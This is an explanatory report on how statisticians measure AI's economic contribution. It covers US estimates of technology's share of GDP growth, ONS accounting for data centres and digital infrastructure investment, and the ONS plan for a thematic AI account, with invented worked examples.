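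Carpinelli and colleagues then took a production-side approach, adding up the growth in value added in three industries: computer and electronics manufacturing, data processing and internet publishing, and computer systems design. This measure covers what existing data centres and software companies produce and sell, as well as new equipment made in the US. In the second quarter, computer systems design contributed 0.38 percentage points, more than the other two industries combined.

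| Percentage points, annualised | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Technology investment, minus technology imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value added of technology industries | 0.5 | 0.7 | no data at the time |
| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The authors estimate that technology investment contributed around 20% of GDP growth over the nine months, although the rounded figures in the table give about 15%. They estimate that the technology industries contributed 40% of growth in the first half. Part of the gap between 20% and 40% arises because the estimates cover different periods. Over the first half alone, technology investment minus imports comes to about 28% of growth. GDP shrank in the first quarter, and shares of growth become unstable when growth is close to zero, so contributions in percentage points are more reliable than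 shares of growth.

The adjustment for imports makes the most difference. The investment firm Evercore ISI, which the paper cites, attributed 70% of growth in the first half to the AI investment boom before subtracting imports, but its results were similar to the paper's after subtracting them. The popular claim that AI was carrying the US economy described spending reasonably well but production poorly. The paper's figures show that consumers contributed far more than AI in the second and third quarters.

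None of these figures isolates AI. The investment total includes payroll software and office laptops, and computer systems design includes people who maintain ordinary websites, which inflates the figures. Other problems may make them too low. Carpinelli and colleagues mention that statisticians may record some AI servers as goods used up in production rather than as investment, and may struggle to adjust for how quickly chips improve. The accounts may also miss some of what a US chip designer earns from production abroad. Subtracting all computer imports also removes computers that households bought or that were still in warehouses, which were never part of business investment. It is difficult to say whether these errors cancel out.

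The paper also estimates what the new data centres will add once they are running. A rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building and cooling. Cloud companies rent one out for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and running it costs about $0.2 million a year. The paper puts the payback time at close to a year, though on these figures it would be five to nine months. It concludes that a year's revenue from new data centres could be about as large as the investment in them.

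However, all that revenue counts directly towards GDP only if the computing goes to final users, such as households with chatbot subscriptions, government departments and foreign customers. Server rent also counts if a company uses the servers to train its own model and records the cost as research and development. A car manufacturer's rent for servers that run its production line does not count, because it is intermediate consumption. The paper assumes that final users take a large share, because few other industries had adopted AI on a large scale, but it identifies no data on the split. This assumption is the weakest part of the estimate, and it becomes less plausible as more businesses adopt AI. The calculation also assumes that every rack is always in use, and it uses advertised rental prices, though large customers negotiate their own contracts.

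### The insurer in all three estimates

The insurer's £4 million from the earlier example helps to explain why nobody can add these results together.

| Insurer's spending | Company list | Adoption survey | Investment minus imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI subscription, £1m | Nothing, if the seller has no UK company | One business using AI | Nothing, because the subscription is not investment |
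| Staff building an AI system, £2m | Nothing, because the insurer does not sell AI | The same business | £2m |
| Imported servers, £1m | Nothing | The same business | £1m of investment minus £1m of imports |
| Result | £0 | 1 business | £2m |

Each of the three results follows correctly from its own rules, so a larger survey or a more complete list of companies would not remove the differences between them.

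In other cases the methods overlap. Suppose the insurer buys its £1 million subscription from a London AI company, which pays £400,000 of that to a British cloud company for computing. Both sellers are on the company list, and the cloud company's staff who provide the service all count as AI staff. If the revenue estimates are accurate, the list shows £1.4 million of AI revenue for a service that cost the customer £1 million. Adding up GVA avoids this double counting, since the AI company's GVA excludes the £400,000 it paid for computing. But a survey of the insurer's spending would record the same £1 million again, and adding that to the sellers' revenue would give £2.4 million.

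The estimates also cover different time periods. Revenue and GVA are annual totals, adoption is measured over a few weeks, and a contribution to growth measures a change from one quarter to the next. A large AI industry adds nothing to growth in a year if it was just as large the year before. The US results come from an economy that designs the leading AI chips and has about half of the world's data centre capacity, so the US percentages do not apply to British GDP.

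National accounts could connect the three kinds of evidence through the rule that the supply of each product must equal its use. Leaving aside taxes and dealers' margins, the rule for AI would be:

UK output + imports = intermediate consumption + household and government consumption + investment + exports

The sector study gives a rough estimate of UK output, although it measures the AI revenue of companies on a list rather than the value of AI products. The adoption surveys indicate how many businesses have something to record as intermediate consumption or investment, but not the amounts. Carpinelli and colleagues' method would give figures for investment and imports, but only for information technology as a whole.

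The largest gap is in data on what businesses pay for AI, and a survey question about spending comes closest to filling it. However, a manager answering by telephone may know roughly what the business spent but not how long the licence runs or whether the seller invoiced from the UK or abroad. Both affect where the payment belongs in the accounts.

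## August 2026: where data centres appear in the UK accounts

The ONS collects figures on what businesses spend on buildings and computers, but it cannot tell how much of either goes into data centres, even though a large physical asset ought to be easier to find in the accounts than an AI subscription.

On 24 August 2026, four weeks before publishing its plan for an AI account, the ONS released two articles in the same series. One, already mentioned, explains where each part of a data centre is recorded in the accounts. The other, *Redefining investment in digital infrastructure in the UK* (2026), estimates investment in a group of assets that includes data centres, broadband cables and phone masts. Neither gives a separate figure for data centres.

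Even counting the buildings is difficult. The government's energy department matched electricity meters to known sites and found 239 data centres in 2024, up from 221 in 2020. That count covers the large "hyperscale" sites of the cloud companies and "co-location" centres, whose tenants rent space and bring their own servers. It leaves out "enterprise" data centres, which organisations such as banks run for their own use. The ONS also cites the consultancy Oxford Economics, which counted 266 in 2024. According to the energy department, data centres' electricity use rose by 41% between 2020 and 2024, while their number rose by only 8%, so the number of buildings is a poor measure of how much computing goes on inside them.

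### From the land to the electricity bill

A hypothetical data centre costs £350 million. A property company buys the land, puts up the building and rents it to a cloud company, which installs servers and sells computing to its customers. The servers are imported, and everything else comes from UK suppliers.

| Spending | Who pays | Line in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fees for buying the land, £2m | Property company | Costs of ownership transfer, in GFCF |
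| Building, with its wiring, plumbing and ventilation, £98m | Property company | Other buildings and structures, in GFCF |
| Back-up generators and power distribution units, £20m | Property company | Other machinery and equipment, in GFCF |
| Imported servers and storage devices, £200m | Cloud company | ICT equipment, in GFCF; imports of goods |
| Software licensed for three years, £30m | Cloud company | Software, in GFCF |

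All £350 million is investment. Subtracting the £200 million of imports leaves £150 million added to GDP while the two companies build and equip the site. The table excludes the price of the land because land is not produced, so buying it is not investment. Architects' and surveyors' fees go into the buildings line once the developer confirms the project.

Cooling is harder to classify. One of the August articles puts the installation of cooling systems under buildings, while the other lists cooling systems under other machinery. Both may be right if the first means equipment built into the structure and the second means separate units. The distinction affects the ONS's wider estimate of digital infrastructure, which includes buildings but excludes other machinery.

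The building work also appears on the production side of GDP, as output of the construction industry. The ONS publishes it every month under "private industrial new work", which also covers factories and warehouses. The output and investment figures can differ for a while because statisticians record construction output when the builders do the work, but investment when the owner makes progress payments. The construction figures also leave out Northern Ireland.

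The servers appear in the trade figures as computers and peripherals, and any networking gear as communication equipment. UK imports of these two product groups rose by a combined £4.7 billion between 2024 and 2025. That increase covers every industry's purchases, including the laptops and phones that shops sell to households, and the trade figures do not show which equipment went to data centres.

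Suppose the cloud company earns £90 million a year once the site is running. It spends £20 million on electricity and water and £15 million on rent, all of which is intermediate consumption, so its GVA is £55 million. On the income side, that GVA consists of £10 million in employees' pay, £3 million in business rates, which the accounts class as a tax on production, and £42 million in gross operating surplus. The rent counts as the property company's output. The cloud company's sales to customers abroad also count as exports of services.

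The small wage bill is realistic. Hewitt (2026) reports in the House of Commons Library briefing *Data centres* that a £10 billion campus in Blyth, Northumberland, should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. Most of the income from a data centre therefore appears as profit, and employment figures would show very little of the AI boom.

A bank that builds a data centre for itself reports no hosting income. Because the bank no longer pays another company for computing, the ONS expects the benefit to appear as lower costs and so higher GVA, which the accounts record under banking.

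Later upgrades to the servers count as investment, and routine repairs count as intermediate consumption. The ONS has no separate depreciation rate for servers and assumes they last as long as other computer hardware, such as office computers. If AI chips go out of date faster than that, the UK's capital stock figures will overstate how much useful computing equipment the country has.

### Coded by the owner's main business

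The ONS draws its survey samples from a register of UK businesses, which it compiles from VAT, payroll tax and company records. The register lists individual sites, called local units, and groups them into reporting units, which answer the surveys. The site in the example would have the code 63110, for data processing and hosting. But the property company submits one return for everything it owns. Because most of its business is property, the ONS records its £120 million of spending on the data centre under real estate. The latest revision of the industry codes will not change this, since the ONS will still code each reporting unit by its dominant activity.

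The cloud company's £230 million goes under data processing and hosting, if that is its main business. One data centre therefore appears in two industries and on five lines of investment. Adding a survey question would not easily recover the total, because neither company paid for the whole data centre and each may know little about what the other spent.

Leasing can also change which industry the servers are recorded under. Under a financial lease, the cloud company takes on the risks and benefits of the servers, so it is their economic owner and they count as its investment. Under an operational lease, the leasing company remains the economic owner, so the same £200 million appears under its industry, even though the computing is the same.

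The ONS has no GVA figure for data centres because they have no industry code of their own. Hewitt cites an estimate of £4.7 billion a year from techUK, the technology industry's trade body, which took an average from a range of international studies. Without British data for comparison, it is hard to judge whether that average fits the UK.

More detailed investment tables help a little. *AI and growth* (Allas, 2026) takes annual investment figures for 62 industry groups, each split into ten types of asset, and sorts them by how closely they are likely to relate to AI. The "probably" group, which includes software and hardware bought by computing and data services companies, made up 2.6% of all non-housing investment in 2025. Buildings in the same industry are in the "possibly" group. Investment in them grew fast and may include data centres, but the figures do not separate data centres from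 offices.

The quarterly figures are even less detailed. An ONS spokesperson attributed strong spending on plant and machinery in the second quarter of 2026 to both computer hardware and weapons systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026).

### What the expanded measure adds

The ONS already publishes a headline measure of investment in digital infrastructure, but it covers only the telecommunications industry's investment in "other structures", a class of civil engineering that includes cables, masts and ducts. Investment on this measure was £3.6 billion in 2025. The measure excludes data centre buildings, servers and software.

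The expanded measure adds a second industry, code 63.1, which covers data processing, hosting and web portals. It also includes more types of asset: other buildings, computer hardware, telecoms equipment, software and databases, and permits to use radio spectrum. The ONS considered including publishers and broadcasters, as American statisticians do, but left them out because they mainly produce content and do not run the systems that carry it.

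Companies in these two industries also buy offices, shops and payroll software, which are not digital infrastructure. The surveys do not separate these purchases from infrastructure, so the ONS assumes that a fixed share of each type of spending is infrastructure. The ONS (2024) set out the shares in an earlier version of the article.

| Type of asset | Share counted as infrastructure | Amount counted in 2025 |
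|---|---|---|
| Buildings, structures and transfer costs | 75% | £5.6bn |
| Software and databases | 60% | £3.8bn |
| Computer hardware | 60% | £0.7bn |
| Telecoms equipment | 80% | About £1.1bn, together with spectrum |
| Radio spectrum permits | 100% | Included in the line above |
| Total | | £11.2bn |

The ONS chose these shares by consulting stakeholders and testing how sensitive the results were to them. It has no direct measurement of the true shares and plans to keep revising its assumptions. The shares affect the total considerably. The £3.8 billion for software implies that the two industries spent about £6.3 billion on software altogether, so a share of 50% would lower the total by about £0.6 billion, and a share of 70% would raise it by the same amount.

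The shares do not affect the growth rate of a single asset, because the ONS multiplies every year's spending by the same number. Hardware would have grown by the same percentage in 2025 whether the share was 60% or 20%. But using a fixed share also means the estimate misses changes in what companies buy. If a hosting company stopped replacing its office computers and spent the same money on AI servers, the estimate would not change.

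When measuring data centres, Canada and the Netherlands count only the structures. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis includes computers and software but leaves out the buildings, because it would be difficult to separate them from offices and other commercial buildings. The ONS faces the same difficulty but relies on an assumption, which makes its figure more complete but less certain.

In the invented example, the amount counted still depends heavily on who owns the assets. The headline measure would include none of the data centre's £350 million. The expanded measure would rise by £138 million, which is 60% of the cloud company's spending on servers and software, and would include none of the property company's spending. If the cloud company had also owned the building, the increase would be £213 million, and only the generators and power units would be left out entirely. If the ONS had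 classified the cloud company under computer programming, which is outside the two industries, the increase would be zero.

To address these gaps, the ONS says it will look at adding racks, cooling and power equipment, and will consider whether computer programming companies own enough infrastructure to include. Data centres owned by property companies are harder to include, because adding the whole real estate industry would also bring in a vast number of ordinary buildings.

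### A new label for old investment

Nearly all of the difference between £3.6 billion and £11.2 billion was already in GFCF, and so in GDP, under buildings, hardware and software. Spectrum permits are an exception, since the accounts treat them as non-produced assets and keep them outside GFCF. The ONS is now classing more of the investment in GFCF as infrastructure, which does not affect the UK's recorded investment or growth.

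On the expanded measure, investment fell by £0.5 billion, or 4.0%, from 2024, when spending on buildings and spending on software each reached a record high. These figures are in current prices, so they reflect changes in prices as well as in what companies bought. The headline measure also fell. After adjusting for prices, the ONS's *Infrastructure in the UK, investment and net stocks* (2026) recorded a drop of £0.2 billion in telecommunications, the first since 2020.

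Hardware investment, by contrast, rose by 54.6% to £0.7 billion, its highest level since 2006. The ONS thinks this probably reflects new data centres for cloud computing and AI, which is plausible, but the rise was only about £0.3 billion and hardware makes up about 6% of the total. Figures in the 2024 article also imply hardware investment of nearly £0.8 billion in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with £0.7 billion being the highest since 2006 unless the ONS has since revised the earlier years down.

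The increase is also tiny compared with the £4.7 billion rise in imports of computers and communication equipment in the same year. Either most of those imports were not for data centres, or the companies that bought servers were mostly outside the two industries. Both could be true, and the published figures do not show how much each explains.

Much of the £11.2 billion is broadband. Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimates that telecoms companies invested £6.8 billion in their fixed networks in 2024 and spent 77% of it, about £5.2 billion, on full-fibre connections. Most such spending falls under buildings and structures, the same line as data centre buildings. The total includes government grants for telecommunications, which rose from £0.2 billion in 2023 to £0.7 billion in 2024, during a programme to bring fast broadband to more of the country.

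The two measures together give a rough upper limit for data centre buildings. The £5.6 billion for buildings and structures includes the £3.6 billion of telecoms structures. If the ONS counts those structures in full, as its description of the method suggests, £2.0 billion remains for everything else. If it applies the 75% share to them as well, £2.9 billion remains. That remainder also covers offices, other buildings and transfer costs, so data centre buildings account for at most about a quarter of the £11.2 billion. The ONS cites industry figures of £1.75 billion a year for current data centre investment, based on data from the construction analysts Barbour ABI, although those figures may include companies that the ONS measure misses.

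AI is a smaller part still, because data centres also store photographs, host websites and process card payments. The ONS names the spread of AI among businesses as one factor behind the growth in digital infrastructure. That may be right for hardware, but it does not explain the total well, because the total fell in 2025 while more businesses were adopting AI.

The ONS warns that its expanded figures are "not official statistics and should not be used for policy- or decision-making", but in the same article it labels them "official statistics in development", the category for figures whose methods it is still working on. The headline measure of £3.6 billion is also in that category, so it is not a firm benchmark either.

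The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025* (2026) observed that most press coverage left the warning out. It correctly attributed the higher figure to a redefinition, but said the ONS had changed what counts that Monday. The ONS actually first published the expanded method in July 2024, with an estimate of £9.2 billion for 2022 against £1.2 billion on the headline measure, and has not yet adopted it. City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned* reported that the new estimate brought the UK into line with standards in other major economies, but no common standard exists yet. An OECD expert group is still working towards one, and the ONS will keep the expanded figures out of its main infrastructure release until the group agrees.

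## September 2026: the ONS approach to an AI account

Neither August article separated AI from everything else that businesses buy from software firms and data centre operators. The ONS plans to do so in its AI account.

The ONS announced the account in July 2026 in *Firmer footing*, a post on its blog by James Benford, the director-general in charge of surveys and economic statistics. Benford wrote that AI was rapidly changing the nature of work and of intangible capital (assets with no physical form, such as software), and that economic measurement had to keep up. He thought the ONS needed to go beyond the new international standards, so in September it would publish the first of a series of articles working towards a thematic account for AI. It was developing its ideas with the IMF, the OECD and other countries' statistics offices.

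Benford said that 29% of companies had adopted AI. The figure is lower than the 35% in the main ONS results because it includes businesses with fewer than ten staff.

Most of the post was about repairing statistics that the ONS already publishes. The progress report published with it listed the AI account among the ONS's main deliverables for the year ahead, along with a broader plan for improving the account later (ONS, 2026). It also listed work that the ONS had given up to free staff for its priorities, including quarterly figures on greenhouse gas emissions and the development of tourism estimates for parts of the UK. Planning a new account while repairing existing statistics and giving up other work suggests that the ONS considers AI a serious gap in its figures.

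NSCASE, the committee that advises on statistical standards, also discussed AI that month. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Committee for Advice on Standards for Economic Statistics minutes* (2026), its new deputy chair, Paul Schreyer, encouraged the UK to take a leading role in measuring AI. Benford saw an opportunity in the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and the committee asked the ONS for a paper on the subject. Benford's post describes the UK as already leading international thinking. That was somewhat overstated in July, when the first article was still two months away. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) had already estimated AI investment across the EU in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper.

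### A method that is "not official statistics"

The ONS states at the top of the September article that "these are not official statistics", but the government's release page for the article has the heading "Official Statistics".

The August releases have the same heading. It appears on the page for the ONS's *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (2026), which explains where spending is recorded and does not estimate data centre investment. It also appears on the page for the ONS estimates of digital infrastructure, just above a sentence in which the ONS calls them official statistics in development. The heading therefore seems to describe the type of release, and the ONS's own wording is the better guide to the status of its contents.

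The difference matters because official statistics can earn accreditation, which the statistics watchdog gives to figures it has independently reviewed. In July, 51 of the ONS's 72 most important regular economic publications (excluding those still in development) were accredited. The September article is several steps short of accreditation because it contains no estimate to review.

### Why the ONS wants an account

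The ONS bases its case on the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use and that changes how they work, as electricity did. It says AI could alter production processes, investment, the demand for labour, how businesses organise themselves, and productivity. The ONS concludes that AI's economic contribution "is not straightforward to observe" in the standard classifications.

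This is a good argument against relying on industry codes, and the government makes a similar one in *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics*, which calls the codes a weak basis for defining frontier technologies. Companies working on these technologies usually make up a small part of many codes, so any total based on codes either includes a lot of unrelated activity or misses some of the companies. The government's answer is to keep lists of companies and update them periodically.

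However, updating a list of companies can change the total even when the companies already on it have not grown, as happened in the AI sector study. An account that starts from the supply and use tables largely avoids this problem, because the tables are meant to cover the whole economy from the start. The difficulty is instead in deciding how much of each figure is AI.

Treating AI as a general-purpose technology also implies that much of its effect will occur in the businesses that use it. Cambridge researchers Coyle and Poquiz argue that AI changes business processes, the quality of services and the organisation of work in ways that official data reflect poorly. They recommend statistics based on tasks and outcomes. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example uses its AI subscription to settle claims in two days instead of ten, and charges the same premiums. A task-based survey could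 pick up the eight days saved. A thematic account would show the £1 million subscription but not the faster service, because nobody paid extra for it.

### Defining AI by what it can do

In its August article on data centres, the ONS uses nearly word for word the definition of AI that countries agreed on for the 2025 SNA. The definition covers four human-like capabilities, which are recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction. Using the same definition should make British figures easier to compare with other countries'.

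The definition leaves open whether a program needs all four capabilities or only one. The September article's short history of AI includes ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that imitated human conversation but could not reason in any serious sense. If one capability is enough, ELIZA was AI, and so are many simple programs written since. If a program needs all four, a bank's fraud detector might not qualify, because it recognises suspicious payments and predicts which are fraudulent but does not hold a conversation. Most people would probably call the fraud detector AI and hesitate over ELIZA, so neither reading quite matches common usage.

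A more practical problem is that the definition describes what a program can do, while the accounts record what people pay for. A £100 office software package may include a word processor, a spreadsheet and an AI writing assistant. The assistant meets the definition, but the buyer and the seller may not know how much of the £100 is for the assistant, so the ONS would have to estimate it.

### Investment, production and use

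The ONS describes the account as one possible way to track AI-related investment, production and use across the economy. It also wants the account to help assess the role of supporting infrastructure such as data centres.

Production, use and investment correspond to different parts of the supply and use tables. Production is the AI that UK businesses make, whoever buys it. Use covers all purchases of AI, including those by businesses, households, government and foreign customers, whether the AI was made in the UK or abroad. Investment is part of use. Because the three overlap, they cannot be added together to get a total for AI.

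The insurer's foreign subscription counts only as use, while the system its own staff built counts as both production and investment. The imported servers count as investment in supporting infrastructure. If the insurer also runs its payroll on them, the account would need a rule for how much of their cost to attribute to AI.

### Products that contain some AI

According to the September article, the ONS has identified several product categories in the UK economy as "AI-relevant" and explained why it chose them. A category can qualify because it contains some AI, even if most of it is something else.

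The August article on data centres lists several categories that illustrate this. The ONS chose them to trace spending on data centres, so they do not define the scope of the AI account. The last two columns of the table below give examples from each category.

| Category in the August article | AI in the category | Other things in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals (product code 26.2) | Servers that train and run AI models | Office laptops and printers |
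| Communication equipment (product code 26.3) | Equipment connecting those servers | Mobile phones |
| Software (a type of investment) | AI models | Operating systems and payroll programs |
| Computer programming and consultancy (industry code 62) | Firms that build AI systems for customers | Firms that maintain ordinary websites |
| Information services (industry code 63) | Cloud computing that runs AI | Website hosting and news agencies |

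The list mixes products, industries and a type of asset, and the account would have to connect them. If a London company sells a bank a three-year licence for an AI model, the same payment could be recorded as output of industry 62, as a software product in the tables and as software investment by the bank.

The ONS explains that a data centre's exports could be recorded under intellectual property, under telecommunications, computer and information services, or under other business services, depending on what it sells. The totals for all three headings also include exports unrelated to AI.

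An advantage of starting from products rather than industries is that compilers would also find software made outside the software industry, such as the software a bank writes for itself.

Until the UK adopts the 2025 SNA, an account within the core framework would show what a company spent on building a model but could not record the model's training data as investment. The ONS hopes to publish experimental estimates of the value of data by the end of 2026.

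### Where an AI share could come from

Once the ONS has chosen its categories, it needs to estimate how much of each is AI. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence*, an OECD paper, offers a precedent. It multiplies figures from national accounts and other public sources by "AI intensity coefficients", which are estimates of the share of spending that relates to AI, based on data on patents, academic programmes and the workforce.

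None of these sources measures spending. Patent counts reflect inventions, so they could give a high share to an industry that does a lot of AI research and a low one to an industry that buys all its AI. Academic programmes show what students are learning, but graduates may take jobs in a different industry or country. Workforce data are closer to what the accounts need, at least for software that firms write for themselves, because the ONS already values that software mainly from wages. But they are a poor guide to what businesses spend on subscriptions.

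The ONS could not copy the whole approach in any case. Fonteneau and colleagues divide AI investment into skills, research and development, data and equipment, and other intellectual property products. National accounts do not count skills as an asset, so spending on an AI degree is not investment in GDP. Counting it as investment would turn the thematic account into an extended one.

### A worked example with an invented product

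Suppose the tables have a product called "software services". UK firms produce £100 billion of it in a year, using up £40 billion of goods and services such as office rent, electricity and cloud computing, so their GVA is £60 billion. To keep the example simple, one industry makes all of the product and nothing else, and there are no taxes on it.

Now assume that 10% of the output is AI, and that making £1 of AI takes the same 40p of inputs as making £1 of other software. The calculation is:

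AI-related GVA = output × AI share × (1 − inputs per £1 of output)

£100 billion × 10% × (1 − 0.4) = £6 billion

That £6 billion is what UK firms add by making AI software. It leaves out whatever their customers gain from using it.

Doubling the assumed share doubles the result. The result also depends on the assumption about inputs. An AI company that rents a lot of computing power might use 70p of inputs for every £1 it sells.

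| Assumed AI share of output | AI-related GVA if inputs are 40p per £1 | AI-related GVA if inputs are 70p per £1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £3.0bn | £1.5bn |
| 10% | £6.0bn | £3.0bn |
| 20% | £12.0bn | £6.0bn |

The highest estimate is eight times the lowest, though all six use the same official figures for output and inputs. An AI company that owns its servers would be closer to the 40p column, because buying servers counts as investment, which GVA does not deduct. Two companies selling identical AI could therefore need different assumptions.

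Balancing the accounts would not show which estimate is right. If AI has a 10% share of output and uses 70p of inputs per £1 of output, it accounts for £10 billion of output, £7 billion of inputs and £3 billion of GVA. The rest of the industry then has £90 billion of output, £33 billion of inputs and £57 billion of GVA, and total GVA is still £60 billion. The total is the same for every other figure in the table, and GDP does not change, because whatever the compiler takes away from AI goes to other software.

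### Checking the share against what buyers spend

Information from buyers could help narrow the range. Suppose the UK also imports £20 billion of software services, of which £8 billion is AI. Adding the £10 billion of AI made in the UK gives a total supply of £18 billion. If the ONS then asked buyers what they had spent on AI, it might get these answers:

| | AI software services |
|---|---|
| UK output, assuming a 10% share | £10bn |
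| Imports | £8bn |
| **Total supply** | **£18bn** |
| Purchases used up by businesses | £16bn |
| Investment by businesses | £4bn |
| Households and government | £1bn |
| Exports | £2bn |
| **Total use** | **£23bn** |

Supply and use should be equal, so £5 billion is either missing from supply or wrongly included in use. If UK firms made £15 billion of AI instead of £10 billion, the AI share is 15%, and AI-related GVA rises from £6 billion to £9 billion, assuming 40p of inputs per £1 of output. GVA stays at £6 billion if the missing £5 billion was imported, or if buyers described £5 billion of ordinary software as AI. Buyers may well do this, since many sellers do. The gap shows that there is an error, but to correct it the ONS would need to know who the sellers were and what they sold.

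This check works only if the figures for buyers come from a separate source. If the compiler applied an assumed AI share to each type of buyer and adjusted the results to add up to £18 billion, the table would balance even if the £18 billion figure were wrong.

The ONS plans to restart its Digital Economy Survey, beginning with a pilot and cognitive testing, in which researchers check that people understand the questions as intended. It expects the survey to improve measurement of AI's effect on the economy. For a check like the one above, the survey would have to ask how much businesses spent and whether they bought from a UK or a foreign supplier. The testing would be especially useful for the office software package, where a respondent has to decide how much of a single bill is for AI.

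### Errors in the share and errors in growth

Small errors in the share can greatly affect estimates of growth. Suppose output of software services rises by 5%, from £100 billion to £105 billion, while prices stay the same and inputs remain at 40p per £1 of output. If the compiler keeps the AI share at 10%, AI-related GVA also rises by 5%, from £6.0 billion to £6.3 billion. With a fixed share, the account would always show AI growing exactly as fast as other software because of how the compiler made the calculation.

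If the true share rose from 10% to 12%, AI-related GVA would be £7.56 billion in the second year, an increase of 26%. In an economy of £3,000 billion, this increase would directly account for about 0.05 percentage points of growth instead of 0.01.

But suppose the compiler's estimate of the share could be wrong by one percentage point in either direction each year. An estimate of 11% in both years gives growth of 5%, while an estimate of 9% followed by 13% gives growth of 52%. Errors in the same direction matter much less. If the compiler is one point too low in both years, AI-related GVA rises by £1.53 billion, and if one point too high, by £1.59 billion, both close to the true £1.56 billion. The ONS therefore has good reason to measure growth with one consistent method, even if it is unsure of the level. If that method uses a patent count or a list of job titles, the error could still change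 over time as companies start calling more of their work AI.

### How far the choice of products changes the answer

The total also depends on which categories the account includes. Suppose hosting and cloud computing is a separate product with output of £10 billion and inputs of £5 billion. If 30% of it serves AI, its AI-related GVA is £1.5 billion, a quarter of the £6 billion from software. The ONS could add this to the AI total or show it separately as supporting infrastructure. Both would follow the accounting rules, but newspapers would probably report whichever total the ONS put first.

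Such choices can greatly change estimates of AI investment. Allas sorted UK investment by how closely it was likely to relate to AI. After adjusting for prices, the "probably" group accounted for about 13% of the increase in non-housing investment between 2022 and 2025, and the "possibly" group for two-thirds, so counting both gives about 80%. Even 13% may be too high, because the "probably" group includes investment unrelated to AI.

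The "possibly" group includes all software investment by industries outside computing and data services, from banks to supermarkets. Allas could not narrow the range further because the official figures do not show how much of that software is AI.

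## What makes AI's contribution hard to isolate

Better survey data could narrow Allas's range, but some obstacles to an AI account have little to do with surveys. The ONS lists conceptual, definitional, data, residency and economic ownership challenges, and says its work on the account will try to resolve them.

The office package with an AI writing assistant can raise all five issues. Whether it counts as AI depends on the definition, and working out what buyers pay for the assistant depends on the data available. Whether the time they save belongs in AI's contribution is a conceptual question. If its engineers work in London for a company in California, residency determines which country records their work, and economic ownership determines which country records the profit.

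### AI sold inside something else

When a software company adds an AI assistant to its office package, the change counts in accounting terms as an improvement to an existing product. The product code and the line in the buyer's accounts stay the same. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, give Microsoft 365, Adobe Acrobat and the coding platform GitHub as examples. They point out that a good price index could treat the assistant as a rise in quality but still wouldn't show which industries were using AI.

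Suppose a subscription package costs £100 a year until the seller adds an AI assistant and raises the price to £115. The seller also offers the assistant on its own for £60. A statistician could attribute the £15 price rise to AI, or split the £115 in proportion to the two stand-alone prices, which gives AI about £43. With a million subscribers, AI's contribution is £15 million under the first method and about £43 million under the second. If the seller had added the assistant without raising the price, the first method would give zero.

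Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to collect administrative or transactions data on the AI services that firms buy. This would work well for stand-alone subscriptions and for firms that pay a developer each time they use its model. It would work less well when an AI assistant is bundled with other software, because a single bill covers both. The seller may know how many customers use the assistant and what it costs to run, but the ONS's surveys don't cover sellers with no UK business.

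American statisticians have looked for other sources. The US supply and use tables separate three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking but have a single category for engineering services, according to Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. No category is only for AI. The three authors, who work at the BEA, consider several ways to split the existing ones:

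- Chip companies' financial reports give revenue, but may not separate American production from foreign production.
- Private research firms sell estimates of AI revenue, which can be expensive.
- Wage data for occupations such as data scientist include a lot of work that is not AI, so they can only set a ceiling.

They also suggest adding questions about AI to official surveys, which they expect to take many years. Two American surveys have already included such questions, but not consistently enough to show a trend.

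### What a system costs and what it is worth

AI that a business builds for itself has no invoice, so the ONS values it at cost. As a result, using AI can reduce recorded investment in AI. The insurer from the earlier example paid developers £2 million to build its first system. If they used an AI coding assistant to build a second, identical system for £1 million, the accounts would record half as much investment.

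A UK government report, *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026), acknowledges this problem in its own figures. It estimates data investment, broadly defined to include software and research, at £287 billion to £303 billion in 2024 and attributes about 85% of that to in-house work. The report notes that adding up costs misses efficiencies from automation and AI, and that these efficiencies would lower the recorded value. Its estimates of how staff divide their time come from a single survey in 2022–23, so they cannot show whether AI has changed that division since.

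The effect on GDP depends on what the developers do next. If they spend the other £1 million of their time on a third system, the insurer's recorded investment stays at £2 million, but it gets two new systems instead of one. Statisticians could show this doubling by recording that the price of a system had halved. If they instead use developers' wages as the price index, they will record no change in the volume of investment.

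Coyle and Poquiz extend the point to advertising jingles, films and other creative work that a business uses for several years. The accounts treat such work as an asset and value it at cost or at market price. AI can produce it for almost nothing, so cost is a poor guide to its value. Market price is little better, because nobody knows what unit to use. Coyle and Poquiz ask whether statisticians should measure a song by its length or its complexity, and whether an AI song should have the same value as one by Taylor Swift.

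They also suggest asking workers in labour force surveys about their tasks, the time each task takes and the technology they use. The answers would help the ONS find developers whose job titles do not mention AI and better estimate the cost of in-house AI, but they would not show its value.

### Gains that appear in other industries

In a June blog post, BEA director Arora (2026) separated three things that statistical agencies are trying to measure: AI's effects on the economy, where and how much people use it, and how much its production adds to economic activity. The BEA planned to publish experimental figures on production that year. Production is the easiest of the three to fit into national accounts because it consists of things made and sold.

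Highfill and colleagues show why the use of AI is harder to isolate. In their example, a software firm pays $25 for three months' access to an AI tool that writes code, and sells a custom program for $100. The AI company's only cost is staff pay. GDP rises by $100, with the AI company adding $25 of value and the software firm adding $75. The researchers warn against treating the $25 as the whole of AI's contribution, because the software firm has probably become more productive too. That gain is part of the firm's profit, and the accounts cannot separate it from the rest.

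If the tool saved $30 of programmers' time, the firm's profit is $5 higher than it would have been without the tool. Finding that $5 requires estimating what the firm would have earned otherwise, but national accounts record only what happened.

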